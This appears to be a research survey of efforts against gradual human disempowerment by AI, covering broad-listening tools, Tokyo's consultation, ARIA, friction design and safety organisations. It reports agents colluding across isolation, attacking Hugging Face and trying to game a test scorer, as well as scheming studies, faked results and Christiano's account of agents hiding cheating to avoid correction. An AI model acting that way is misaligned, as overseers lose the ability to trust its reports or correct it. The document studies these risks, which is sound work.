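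Boudreaux also writes down his ideas before he consults a model, because he expects to accept whatever it gives him, and he treats convenience as a possible warning sign. Users in the Claude study tended to give favourable ratings to conversations that put their judgement at risk, which suggests his caution is justified.

### Robots and the count of delegated work

No organisation appears to regularly measure and publish how much authority AI holds across an economy or a government. CBS News describes tracking how much work people hand to AI and which jobs AI can do as a first step. If AI displaced thousands of call-centre workers, for example, detailed figures would help governments respond. In the same article, Margaret Mitchell warns that measurement achieves little unless companies act on it.

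Robocurve, Jay Chooi's company, studies which physical jobs AI can do. It does not measure people's influence. According to its profile from the start-up investor Y Combinator, models that look strong in simulation can perform much worse in the real world, so Robocurve builds tests with physical robots. It has released the first version of Inspect Robots, an open-source testing framework, and run a first pilot that scored a frontier model on a real robot.

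According to Extruct AI, a company database, the framework can run any model on any robot body and keeps full logs of each test. A separate catalogue, World Evals, describes physical tasks with reproducible set-ups, so two laboratories could give different robots the same job and compare the results. Robocurve wants to help society prepare for the pace of progress in robotics. Measuring that pace would require repeating the same tests on successive generations of models and robots, which one pilot cannot do.

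*Where autonomy works*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reviews the evidence as of 2026 on how reliable, fast and expensive robots are at particular tasks, and how well they adapt to new places and objects. Robots that mainly need to find their way around are already in commercial use. They deliver food in several cities, move goods in warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure. Companies have not yet deployed robots commercially for most industrial and household tasks. The near-complete replacement of human labour that the 2025 paper considers is still some way off, at least in physical work.

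A robot's abilities are also only indirect evidence of how much influence people have. A benchmark might show that a robot can pack boxes, and a sales figure might show that a warehouse bought fifty of them. Wage records could then show how much income the packers lost, which affects their bargaining power. To find out whether people still control the warehouse, a researcher would need to know who sets its targets, who can stop the machines and how often anyone does.

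## Which groups build tools and institutions to preserve human influence?

Several organisations hope to protect people's influence by helping them deliberate, bargain and decide nearly as fast as organisations that run on AI can act. Suppose a company's AI systems can redesign a proposed data centre in a day, but the town council needs three months to consult residents. By the time the council objects to the noise, the company may have moved the site and prepared a new legal case. The council would have more say if it could hear from thousands of residents within a week.

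The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), written by the developers of one such tool, argues that groups can handle harder questions if their decision-making tools improve as quickly as AI does. It adds that automated analysis cannot replace human discussion but can give people better information. The approach depends on AI strengthening people's judgement without replacing it. A council that accepted every software summary without question would decide faster, but the software would be making more of the decision.

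### The AI Objectives Institute

The internet pioneer Peter Eckersley founded the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research lab. The institute works on markets and bureaucracies as well as AI, according to its donation-site profile, *Ai Objectives Institute*. In May 2026, Collins listed gradual disempowerment among its streams of work. The institute describes its strategy as differential technological development, advancing technologies that make AI easier to govern ahead of those that only make it more powerful.

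Talk to the City, the institute's open-source tool for finding out what large groups of people think, fits that strategy. Turan, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, helped develop it. The tool addresses a similar problem to the paper but was not a response to it, since work on the tool began in February 2023, two years before the paper appeared.

An opinion poll can reach thousands of people but asks them narrow questions, while a focus group goes into detail with only a few. Turan and McKenzie (2024), in *How can AI be used to inform policymaking?*, describe how Talk to the City tries to combine the two. People answer an open question in their own words, in writing or on video, and a language model analyses the answers in four steps:

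1. The model reads all the answers and drafts a list of topics and subtopics.
2. It extracts the main claims from each answer and files them under a subtopic, with the person's original words attached.
3. It merges claims that mean the same thing.
4. The software ranks the topics by how many claims they contain and produces an interactive report. Readers can click through from a topic to a claim, and from there to the quotations behind it.

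For example, a union might ask hospital staff what would improve their working conditions. One nurse writes that the last bus leaves before her shift ends, and another writes that the car park is unlit. The report could group both answers under "getting home safely", a subject that a questionnaire about pay and hours would have missed.

In 2024 the institute estimated that analysing about 100 paragraph-long answers usually cost less than $10, so both tenants' groups and ministries could afford it. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, said this kind of analysis used to take senior researchers about a month.

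### What the tool gets wrong

The institute's most careful check took place in Michigan in 2023, when it worked with Silent Cry, a non-profit that supports people who have been in prison, to interview 12 people on video. The model extracted 529 claims, and each participant reviewed their own. They flagged 26 (4.9%). The team corrected 11 and removed the other 15, some of which were accurate but repeated another claim.

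Participants could review only what the model had extracted. One woman described leaving prison, failing to find a home and moving into an abandoned house because she felt safest there. She repaired it over several years, and the owner eventually signed it over to her. Every version of the report kept the general demand for better access to homes but left her story out of the evidence on housing. The error rate doesn't count omissions like this, and a campaigner might care more about the missing story than about a few misfiled claims.

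A larger test in Taiwan produced a different kind of mistake. In late 2023, more than 400 people gave over 2,000 opinions in five workshops on AI. The model identified worries about society and culture that came up in workshops on separate subjects, such as medical data and education. But it also merged two speakers' questions about smart wheelchairs into a claim that caregivers would visit hospitals less often. One speaker had asked whether the wheelchairs would mean fewer hospital trips for patients, and the other whether fewer people would need to accompany them.

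The person who runs the analysis also has some control over the result, because they can edit the instructions to the model, including how many topics it should find and which themes it should look for. For example, a mayor who suggested "parking" and "litter" might get a report that left out complaints about the mayor. The institute's main safeguard is that readers can inspect the quotations and download the data behind a published report.

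Turan and McKenzie also warn that because developers train models to avoid offensive language, the models could soften or misstate unpopular opinions. They argue that a model, unlike a human analyst, at least has nothing to gain from the outcome. But the "AI-AI bias" that Kulveit and his colleagues found suggests that a model can be biased without having anything to gain.

Faster analysis doesn't make people take part. When the Mina Foundation, which governs a blockchain project, tried Talk to the City on its own proposals, fewer than half of its members responded, and many voted without giving reasons.

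### What changed in Tokyo

Tokyo is the clearest case of a government changing something after such an exercise. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, ran for governor in 2024 and, according to Tang, used Talk to the City and another tool, Polis, to develop his platform with the public. He lost to Yuriko Koike, whose government then made him an adviser. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Driving Change with AI* describes how the city used the same general method, "broad listening", to write its long-term plan, the Tokyo 2050 Strategy. In *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening*, the software developer nishio names Talk to the City as one of the tools used.

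The city received 27,915 opinions. According to Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *ブロードリスニングによって集まった意見について*, a summary of the results in Japanese, officials then reorganised the plan's policy fields. They added a new field for young people and split several others:

| Old field | New fields |
|---|---|
| Children | Children; raising children |
| Culture and entertainment | Culture and entertainment; tourism |
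| Urban functions | Town planning and housing; infrastructure and transport |
| Safety and security | Urban resilience; disaster preparedness; neighbourhood safety; healthcare |

Tourism had no field of its own until people sent in many comments about it, including complaints that visitors were crowding out residents. A separate field can matter in a bureaucracy because it gives officials a subject to plan for and report on. But the summary only matches opinions to policies, so it doesn't show which policies would have been different without the consultation.

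Officials also kept control of the agenda, excluding matters outside the city's powers, such as national taxes and election rules. Anyone could send an opinion, including people who lived elsewhere, so the results reflect the views of those who chose to write in, not those of Tokyo's population. This could become a serious weakness as AI improves, because a company could generate thousands of plausible letters in favour of its own project. The institute says that Talk to the City is not suitable for votes that require proof of identity.

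### Asking the public to write the rules for AI

Some groups have used similar methods to give people influence over AI systems. OpenAI funded ten such experiments in 2023. *Recursive Public*, by Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, describes one whose organisers asked about 1,000 people for their priorities in governing AI. The organisers wanted decision-makers and the public to respond to each other repeatedly, because people consulted only once can't react to what decision-makers do with their answers.

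The Meaning Alignment Institute, which argues that people need to align institutions along with AI, ran another of the ten. About 500 Americans discussed with a chatbot how an AI system should answer contested questions, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot asked what they thought was important in such a choice and turned each answer into a short description of a value. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser. These judgements formed a map of values, and 89% of participants felt the process represented them well.

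In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies how the public can help govern new technology, worked with Anthropic to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the principles that had broad support. This model showed less bias than one trained on the company's own principles and performed about equally well in language and mathematics.

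These experiments show that large groups can agree on usable instructions for AI, but the participants only advised the companies, which were free to ignore the results. Even a company that followed the public's instructions exactly could sell the model to employers who used it to replace their staff.

### What forecasting could add

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and are scored on accuracy, could help voters and officials predict the consequences of a decision before they make it. Turan became its chief executive in 2024.

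Conditional forecasting would probably be the most useful technique. Suppose a government is deciding whether a person must approve every refusal of a disability benefit. Forecasters could estimate what share of refusals courts would overturn in 2030 with and without the rule. If they expected 10% with the rule and 20% without it, opponents would have to explain why the rule's cost outweighed the extra mistakes.

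When forecasters predict what will happen with and without a rule, nobody can check both forecasts, because the rule will either pass or fail. Comparing the two forecasts can also mislead if a careful government is both more likely to pass the rule and more likely to make good decisions anyway. Forecasters also need questions with clear answers, so they could predict labour's share of GDP, but not AI's share of major company decisions while nobody publishes that figure.

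AI systems can also make forecasts, and if they become much better at it than people, officials might simply follow them. Metaculus has one advantage over an ordinary AI adviser because it scores forecasts, so an official can check a forecaster's record on similar questions before deciding how much to trust it.

### AI delegates

People could also let AI bargain for them. For example, a tenant could set a maximum rent, have an AI agent negotiate the lease with the landlord's agent, and then decide whether to approve the final terms. This could help people who lack the time or confidence to negotiate. To work safely, each agent would have to confirm whom the other represented, keep its client's limit secret, and produce an agreement both sides could enforce.

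ARIA, the British public funder, pays for research on these problems. It has £800 million in backing and considerable freedom over how it spends the money. Its Scaling Trust programme has nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate, negotiate and check each other's claims on people's behalf, according to *ARIA*, a funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* sets out a three-part programme. One part, the Arena, will host open competitions between teams of agents in digital and physical settings, with a multi-million-pound prize pool. The other two fund open-source tools and theory that could replace trial and error with firmer guarantees.

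ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) opened the programme's first funding round in February. As of October 2026, teams could apply for £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting 3 to 18 months, and the next deadline was 31 October. ARIA expected to fund only a few projects this way and planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026.

Scaling Trust has a different purpose from the 2025 paper. In ARIA's *Scaling Trust FAQs Webinar 1*, staff told applicants that it was "not an AI safety programme" and that proposals that focused too much on safety would be at a disadvantage. They pointed applicants with such proposals to ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, where Ammann has worked. That £59 million programme aims to develop mathematical methods for checking that AI systems stay within limits people have set.

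The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI, has helped test how well AI agents handle conflicts of interest. In a 2024 contest, entrants built agents for written scenarios such as haggling over a price or deciding whether to join a strike. The agents often did badly in unfamiliar situations, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. An agent dealing with a difficult landlord on a tenant's behalf would need both skills.

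Better AI agents might not make bargaining fairer. If a landlord can afford a more capable agent than a tenant can, the tenant might lose by more than before. The tenant may also stop reading the terms and approve whatever the agent recommends. Public access to good agents would help with the first problem, but the second requires people to keep checking what they approve.

### Deliberate friction

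Margaret Mitchell proposes "strategic friction", which means deliberately making some systems less convenient. She told CBS News that technology companies usually want their products to be "frictionless", but that a well-placed obstacle can draw attention to something people would otherwise miss. Both AI developers and the organisations that use AI could add such obstacles. For example, a benefits office might hide the software's recommendation until an official had read the file and written down a provisional decision.

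Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued in a 2025 paper that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. They ranked systems by how much control people give up, from a model whose output has no effect on a program's next action to an agent that writes and runs its own code, and argued that the risks to people grow with each level. Their paper supports keeping people involved, but they did not test any particular stopping point.

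Older experiments help fill that gap. In a 1999 study on Collins's reading list, by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people who used an imperfect decision aid did worse than people who had none. A 1995 study by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, also on the list, found that people supervising an automated system had more trouble noticing its errors and stepping in than people who did the task by hand. These results suggest that adding a human supervisor isn't enough if the supervisor has nothing to do until something goes wrong.

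In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested friction more directly in an experiment with 199 participants. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting, or asking for it. They followed bad suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, so a company that designed its software around customer satisfaction would probably remove these features.

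Friction can also stop working once people get used to it. Most internet users accept cookie notices without reading them, and officials could come to approve AI recommendations in the same way. Having officials give a written reason or a first guess takes longer, but they would find it harder to do without thinking. Douglas calls for AI that complements people, and such a system could make the pause useful by prompting officials with good questions.

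### Would competitors who skip these steps win?

One objection is that preserving human influence takes time and money, so rivals that skip this work could undercut everyone else, as in Critch and Russell's "production web" scenario.

Mitchell replies that firms which remove people become fragile. If nobody has practised a task, nobody can take over when the AI fails. That gives a company a selfish reason to keep some people involved, but only where it would bear the loss itself. Suppose a human check costs £20,000 a year and prevents a 2% annual chance of a £2 million accident. The check avoids an average of £40,000 a year in losses, so a sensible rival would copy it. If the accident would instead poison a river and the company would never have to pay for it, keeping the check would lose the company £20,000 a year.

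In cases like the river, governments could require the same check from everyone. European Union law limits lorry drivers to nine hours at the wheel on most days, so a haulage company can let its drivers rest without losing business to rivals, as long as they obey the law too. Kulveit also thinks people have to avoid a direct contest with the machines, and told CBS News that if people are just competing with them, "we will probably lose". Like safeguards against coups, rules requiring these checks would have to come early.

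The AI Objectives Institute aims to make participation faster. If software can summarise a debate while it is still going on, consulting people may delay an organisation by hours instead of months. This weakens the objection that consultation is too slow but doesn't remove it, since people still need time to think and argue.

Japanese politics offers some evidence that consultation can even be an advantage. Anno later founded the party Team Mirai, which won 11 seats in the lower house election of February 2026, according to FCCJ's *Takahiro Anno, Team Mirai leader* (2026). Before the election, the party's AI app had collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 policy suggestions, according to Schneier on Security's *Team Mirai and Democracy* (2026). The party considered this feedback but still refused to join its rivals in promising a consumption tax cut, so its leaders had not left their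 decisions to the software or the public.

Consultation may not explain the party's result, because voters could have liked its tax policy or its enthusiasm for technology. The consultations also vary in depth. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) describes one on the size of parliament in which AI condensed more than 36,000 messages into 13 findings, although most of the conversations were short. Still, the party both listened to voters and won their support.

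Elections give politicians a reason to listen to voters, but armies have no similar incentive to pause in battle. An army whose weapons wait for a person's approval may lose to one whose weapons don't, before anyone can judge whether the pause was wise. A country's laws can't bind its enemy, so preserving that pause would depend on an agreement between rivals and a way to verify that both were keeping it.

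## What do general AI safety organisations contribute?

Most AI safety organisations study whether particular AI systems deceive people, escape their developers' control or cause harm. They might test whether a system that plans a hospital's rotas lies about what it has done or uses passwords nobody gave it. They would not usually study whether the hospital still employs anyone who could write a rota, or how much bargaining power its staff have left. Their work still matters for gradual disempowerment, because people who hand tasks to AI need to know whether they can trust it, and a system that hid its mistakes would make the handover harder to notice and reverse.

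### Estimating failures too rare to observe

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded and now leads again after working for the US government. Its researchers want to predict what a model will do by understanding how it works inside, instead of running it and watching. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes a plan to explain why a neural network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and train it to avoid the predicted failures. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* treats predicting how often a model will cause a catastrophe as an estimation problem.

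Ordinary testing is bad at finding an AI system's worst failures because they may be rare. Suppose a system that handles payments would empty a customer's account once in every million requests. Testers would need to run about three million requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen once. A bank that handled ten million requests a day with this system would have about ten accounts emptied daily.

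Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) made some progress on a much simpler version of the problem in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. They estimated the average output of a small neural network over random inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and average the results. They instead started with statistics that describe the inputs, such as how much the values vary and whether they vary together, and calculated how each layer would change those statistics.

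If a network has *n* units in each layer and the acceptable error is *ε*, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*². The best of the new methods takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*² if *ε* is small enough and the number of layers is fixed. In tests on networks with 256 units per layer, the new methods beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and their advantage grew as the events became rarer.

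These networks were untrained, with random weights. The models that companies sell are far larger and have structure that comes from training. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still thinks the attempt is worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and few other groups are preparing a replacement.

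### METR and the Hugging Face attack

METR studies how much AI agents can do without human help. One of its main measures is the length of task that an agent can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It also investigates agents that do things nobody asked them to do.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

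Nobody had told the agents to carry out the attack, and they recognised that it lay outside their assigned tasks. They took part mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in a summary of the investigation that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

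In gradual disempowerment, people grant AI the authority themselves, so the investigation is a better example of it than the attack. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and six days at OpenAI's offices, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to review other AI. People could then remain officially responsible for safety while AI did most of the checking.

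Outside investigators also depend on the companies they investigate. OpenAI set the scope of METR's work and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents.

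### Apollo, the UK institute and LawZero

Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning they pursue a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published an attempt to train this behaviour out of two OpenAI models. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding information that a user would want, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also became more likely to reason that someone was testing them, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

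An honest model would make delegation safer. It could also make delegation more common, because a company that trusted its AI system to report its own mistakes would have less reason to pay people to look for them.

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government, often before their release, and funds outside research such as the ARC study. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the best models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The institute also studies how people use AI. About a third of its UK survey respondents had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and the institute noted that people had begun to trust AI agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets. Repeating these measurements every year could produce some of the missing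 statistics on delegation to AI.

LawZero is a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 to develop AI without goals of its own. Its best-known publication, which Bengio and colleagues released earlier that year, proposes rather than tests a "Scientist AI". This system would not plan or act, but would generate several possible explanations of its observations and use them to estimate how likely an answer was to be true. Developers could also use it to check another AI system, for example by blocking any action whose estimated risk of harm was too high.

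A system with no goals, such as a Scientist AI, would have no reason to seize power, but people might still stop thinking for themselves if its answers were good. A minister who put every question to it and always accepted the most probable answer would no longer be making the decisions.

### Christiano's warning about takeover

Christiano's 2019 essay described a failure that unfolded slowly. In the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, he warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. In the published lectures, Christiano and Wiblin explain that by "takeover" he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth. They say that even a US president would be as unable to stop these systems as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military.

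He argues that the danger comes from the way developers train agents. Training rewards high scores, which agents can sometimes get by cheating. Developers penalise the cheating they catch, which might teach an agent either to be honest or to cheat where nobody will notice. A much more capable agent could protect its score most reliably by preventing people from detecting the cheating or regaining control afterwards.

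Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same path as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He told BetaKit before the lectures that such incidents had so far caused only "very small-scale harms".

Christiano's short timescale depends on AI speeding up AI research. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argues that AI produced more progress in mathematics during October than the whole previous decade had, and that machine learning could be next. He concedes that machine learning is messier and more limited by a shortage of computing power. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two-thirds,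 up from half two months earlier, though he has low confidence in the data behind this estimate. According to Christiano, three METR researchers reached a similar conclusion after weeks of studying private data at Anthropic, but they could not publish their results, so outsiders cannot check them.

He has given several probabilities for different events and conditions. The first two come from his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026).

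| Source | Probability | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Personal statement*, September 2026 | 4% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within one year |
| *Personal statement*, September 2026 | 15% | The same within three years |
| *Returning to ARC*, 2026 | Around 20–30% | AI takeover overall, with no date given |
| Hinton Lectures, November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover if developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way |

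The 50% figure attracted the most attention, but Christiano doesn't expect developers to take the fastest route. He said in the lectures that the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic government policies, but he didn't give a number. The 15% estimate predates the October results in mathematics, so his current figure may be higher. He describes all such numbers as subjective, and they don't come from a model.

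Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September and gave the lectures in a personal capacity. One researcher argued in response to the appointment that AI companies had captured much of the AI safety field and that Christiano could no longer speak honestly about them. The lectures are some evidence against the second claim, since he said publicly that the industry's current course could end in disaster. Infobae also cites the technology site Gizmodo, which noted that urgent warnings help some safety organisations raise money but thought it cynical to explain the warnings by that alone.

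### Competition as natural selection

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, comes closer than most general safety organisations to describing gradual disempowerment. Its warning about human enfeeblement, which Collins quotes, starts with businesses replacing more kinds of workers with AI, perhaps causing mass unemployment. The centre appears to have no research programme on this risk, since Collins mentions none and 80,000 Hours does not list the centre.

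Its director, Dan Hendrycks, gave the warning a theoretical basis in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution requires variation, a way for traits to pass to the next generation, and some variants spreading more than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. Suppose several delivery firms use AI agents to choose suppliers, and some agents wait for a manager's approval while others act at once. If the faster agents win more business, other firms buy them, and developers build the next version from the one that sold best. After a few rounds hardly any agents wait for approval, even though no agent sought power and no firm set out to take the decision away from its managers.

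Hendrycks adds that the usual reasons animals cooperate may not protect people. Animals often help their relatives, but people and AI systems are not related. Animals also exchange favours, but people may have little to offer a system that does everything better. The second point closely resembles the 2025 paper's argument about implicit alignment.

The comparison with evolution has a weakness, because people decide which AI systems to copy. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by selecting animals that obeyed them, and buyers could do the same with AI. If the law required a manager's approval for large contracts, agents that waited for approval would spread instead. Hendrycks can reply that companies and armies choose AI systems under pressure from rivals, so they may not feel free to choose obedient ones. His argument is therefore strongest where nobody can set common rules, as between hostile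 states.

The centre's most useful evidence may come from its own test, which gives AI systems freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. Christiano said in his second lecture that AI did under 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and now does around 40%. The test measures how much paid work AI can do without a person, which the argument about wages depends on. It doesn't show how many clients have stopped hiring freelancers, since a client might still want someone to discuss the job with or to blame if it goes wrong.

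### The International AI Safety Report

More than 100 experts wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired and over 30 countries backed. They class loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliable systems, and treat risks to autonomy and jobs separately as systemic risks. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. When they published the report in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face attack, they judged that existing systems lacked the abilities this would require but were improving in relevant areas. They also noted that experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

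In their discussion of autonomy, the experts cite early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people too ready to accept its suggestions. For example, a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without AI, they found growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so another change at the same time may explain the drop.

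Gradual disempowerment spans these two categories. If doctors lose a skill, that affects their autonomy. If hospitals then cannot switch the software off because nobody else can do the work, they have also lost some control, even though the software works perfectly. The first edition of the report, published in January 2025, called this "passive" loss of control, in which people stop overseeing AI systems because they trust them too much or cannot keep up. It concentrated on "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight.

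### Would solving alignment be enough?

People who think alignment would be enough expect AI to help with whatever problems remain. For example, a pensions regulator could ask an aligned system whether funds should let software cast their votes at company meetings. The system might warn that within ten years nobody at the funds would know how to judge a merger, and suggest a rule that kept some votes with people. One reason 80,000 Hours gives for thinking that gradual disempowerment may not be a pressing problem is that, if humanity avoids the other dangers of AI, it will have advanced AI to guide it through this one. Davidson similarly thinks that aligned systems would warn leaders before they lost power.

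But an accurate warning doesn't change the incentives. Suppose two insurers each employ people to review the claims their software rejects. Each insurer's AI system warns that if both dismiss their reviewers, neither will be able to tell in five years whether its software is treating customers fairly. Each also points out, correctly, that an insurer that keeps its reviewers while its rival doesn't will have to charge more and lose customers. Both insurers have been advised accurately, and both dismiss their reviewers. Christiano sees the same pressure at a larger scale, and told his Toronto audience that refusing to use powerful AI while other companies and countries used it would carry its own risks.

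People also have more reason to defer to machines when the machines' advice is good. Collins notes that a large body of research since 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared statistical prediction with human judgement, has shown that statistical prediction can do better in some fields. He has argued for giving more decisions to machines, but he still fears where the process could end. A judge who overruled a more accurate system to preserve human control would make more mistakes, and defendants would suffer from them.

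AI's help could also come too late. Christiano suspects that AI systems may keep producing "slop" when asked for strategic advice, because training favours work that looks good in the short term. Nobody can quickly score advice about how a country should be governed in thirty years. If AI can run an insurer's claims department long before it can give good strategic advice, companies could come to depend on it before it can give useful warnings.

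Alignment would probably help most where only a few parties have to agree, as in Davidson's scenario, and least where thousands of companies each gain a little by removing people. Those companies' systems would be aligned with the companies, so an insurer's AI might advise the directors well and tell customers nothing. Customers and governments would need trustworthy systems of their own, which is one reason alignment research still matters to people who think it is not enough.

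## Which groups would slow or stop AI development?

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people out of jobs and decision-making. If they are right and nobody has a plan to stop it, one answer is to limit the technology that makes people replaceable. An insurer can't dismiss its claims reviewers if no software can do their work. A limit on AI development would also be easier to enforce than a rule about how to use AI, because only a few companies train the most capable models, while thousands of insurers, banks and ministries might adopt them.

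The premise that nobody has a plan is open to dispute. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz knows of no good solution and finds all the known options horrible. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay replied that "corrigibility", meaning AI that lets people correct it, would solve exactly this problem. But people can keep the ability to correct a system and still not use it, like a corporate board that has learned never to overrule its AI.

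Most groups that want to slow or stop AI development fear an AI takeover or human extinction more than a gradual loss of human control. Their proposals might reduce both risks, depending on what they would stop.

### Slower, paused or banned

Under a slowdown, governments or companies limit the speed of development without stopping it. For example, they might agree to increase the computing power used for training by no more than half each year. A conditional pause stops certain work until stated conditions are met, such as an independent inspection. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, would leave other kinds of AI legal. It would do little to protect call-centre workers' jobs, since answering phones doesn't require superintelligence.

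The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has proposed a regulator that could pause high-risk training and suspend services whose risks nobody can control, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The statement had more than 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter reported on it.

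### How could countries verify a halt?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its history on the mathematics of alignment. It now argues for an international halt, and its technical governance team studies how one could work. In 2025 two of the team's researchers, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, compared a halt with three alternatives: a single American project, light regulation, and a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They favoured building an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI work, and then using it to halt development.

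The team published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under its terms, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations). Anyone who owned more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent in other AI chips, would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors could monitor.

The two limits work together. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. Someone with 16 hidden chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but someone with 1,000 would need only a month. Inspectors could therefore ignore small collections of chips and concentrate on large ones, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and require chips from a handful of manufacturers.

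An earlier report by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, from 2024, surveyed ways to check compliance, including inspections of data centres, tracking of chips and protection for whistleblowers. Intrusive methods such as inspections could begin fairly soon, but less intrusive ones, like devices that prove what a chip has been doing without revealing a company's secrets, need more research.

Better training methods would weaken any limit on computing power. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what had previously taken 8 × 10²⁴. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. This ban is much harder to verify than a limit on computing power, because a researcher can work out a new method on a laptop. The team acknowledges this kind of weakness and says that the political will for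 an agreement doesn't yet exist.

The draft would leave current AI applications available, so it would do little to stop a ministry from handing more decisions to models it already uses.

### Scenarios, report cards and public records

The Future of Life Institute is best known for its open letters, including a 2023 call for a six-month pause, but it also evaluates AI companies. In its July 2025 AI Safety Index, it gave no company more than a D for planning to prevent existential risks. The index helps show whether companies are ready for the systems they say they are building, but it doesn't measure whether their customers still control their own institutions.

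The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, comes closer to gradual disempowerment in his 2025 essay *Control Inversion*. He compares people in charge of superintelligent AI to a chief executive who works far more slowly than the company. If the staff get through fifty working days for each of the chief executive's, they make ten weeks of decisions in the day it takes the chief executive to read a report. Waiting for approval would ruin the business, so even loyal staff would start to work around their boss. Aguirre would still allow powerful AI tools, as long as developers did not combine high intelligence, broad ability and autonomy in one system.

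The AI Futures Project, a research non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, writes detailed scenarios. In *AI 2027*, from April 2025, a fictional company automates its own research and then finds evidence that its newest system has goals of its own. In one ending the company carries on, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other it slows down and builds systems that people can understand, but a small committee ends up in control of superintelligence. *AI 2027* doesn't recommend either ending. It shows how slowing down could prevent a takeover and still leave most people without power, though it isn't evidence that these events will happen.

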